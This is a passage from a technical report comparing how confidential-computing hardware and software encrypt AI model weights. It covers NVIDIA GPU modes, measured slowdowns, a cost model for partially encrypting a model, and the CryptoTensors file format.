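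The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a graphics processor with external video memory, is a closer match to SEAL's setting. Its confidential mode encrypts all traffic between the processor and that memory, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). The notes don't include a speed figure, but the product shows that fully encrypting this kind of bus is practical enough for a commercial product.

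Nvidia's larger data-centre graphics processors avoid the problem differently. Their confidential mode leaves the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, unencrypted (Tinfoil, 2026). It encrypts the main processor's memory, the connection to the graphics processor and, on Blackwell models, the NVLink connections between graphics processors. An adversary would have to get inside the package to read the weights. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists sophisticated physical attacks as outside the design's scope.

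Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on B200 processors by running the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Well-configured language models lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their throughput, while standard software could lose 30 to 40 per cent. Training on eight processors lost 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that the weights are encrypted in the graphics processor's memory, which conflicts with Tinfoil's account. However, their list of encrypted boundaries does not include that memory.

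The slowdown in confidential mode comes from communication between the main processor and the graphics processor. Each task that the main processor sends takes at least 12 microseconds longer in this mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 tasks per token, the mode slowed generation by a factor of 2.41, and bundling the tasks into one reduced that factor to 1.04. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), matrix multiplication on a newer graphics processor, the B300, ran at 0.998 times its normal speed in confidential mode. The chip doesn't decrypt weights as it generates text, so encrypting fewer of them would save almost nothing once the model has loaded.

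| | Evidence | What the design encrypts | Where weights remain readable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessera | Model based on measured delays | All weights in shared memory | On the accelerator chip | About 1.5% of bandwidth |
| SeDA, extended | Simulation | All data in external memory | On the accelerator chip | Negligible |
| ST Neural-ART | Shipped | All weights in external memory | In the accelerator, and briefly in working memory | 3–4 cycles of latency |
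| RTX PRO 6000 | Shipped | All traffic to video memory | On the graphics chip | Not reported |
| B200 | Shipped, measured | Main memory and connections between processors | On the graphics chip and in HBM | 1–3% when well configured |

### Three cost settings

The case for partial encryption depends on how much slower the protected part runs. If protection makes a computation k times slower, and a fraction f of the model's computation needs it, the total time relative to an unprotected model is about

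1 + f(k − 1).

This estimate leaves out the overhead of moving data between the protected and unprotected parts. The table uses Tessera's projected overhead for memory encryption, the upper figure of 50 times for TEEs on user devices, and an illustrative 10,000 times for homomorphic encryption.

| Share of computation protected | 100% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption | 1.02× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
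| Slow TEE | 50× | 5.9× | 1.5× |
| Homomorphic encryption | 10,000× | 1,001× | 101× |

With memory encryption, leaving 90 per cent of the weights unencrypted increases speed by less than 2 per cent. Partial memory encryption makes sense only on chips whose encryption engines are too slow, such as older chips.

In a slow TEE, the saving can determine whether the model is usable. This assumes that the TEE runs on the device's main processor. If the TEE includes a graphics processor, as with the B200, k is close to 1 and the saving mostly disappears. A phone app's developer cannot choose the customer's hardware, so TEEs that run only on the main processor will matter for some time.

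Computing under homomorphic encryption is so slow that even a small encrypted part of a model takes up most of the running time. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a model with about 100 million parameters needed several minutes for one pass. *Cerium* (2025) puts the memory requirement for Llama 3 8B at 112 terabytes, about 7,000 times the size of its 16-bit weights. PrivDNN therefore encrypts only a few neurons. Such a scheme can avoid almost all the overhead of full encryption and still be far slower than an unencrypted model.

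### Partial encryption in products

None of the shipped products described here encrypts only the weights that matter most. STMicroelectronics recommends leaving some of its accelerator's settings unencrypted because decrypting them takes extra steps, but that recommendation does not cover weights.

The closest software example is CryptoTensors, a proof-of-concept file format that lets a developer choose which weight tables to encrypt. For Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random 10 per cent of the tables added about 5 per cent to the time taken to save the file, while encrypting all of them added 56 to 60 per cent. Most of the extra time went on copying data, not encryption, so better software could shrink the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that encrypting only the fine-tuned or proprietary parts gives strong confidentiality, but they do not test whether this protection withstands retraining.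 The format protects only the stored file, because the loader leaves decrypted weights in ordinary memory.
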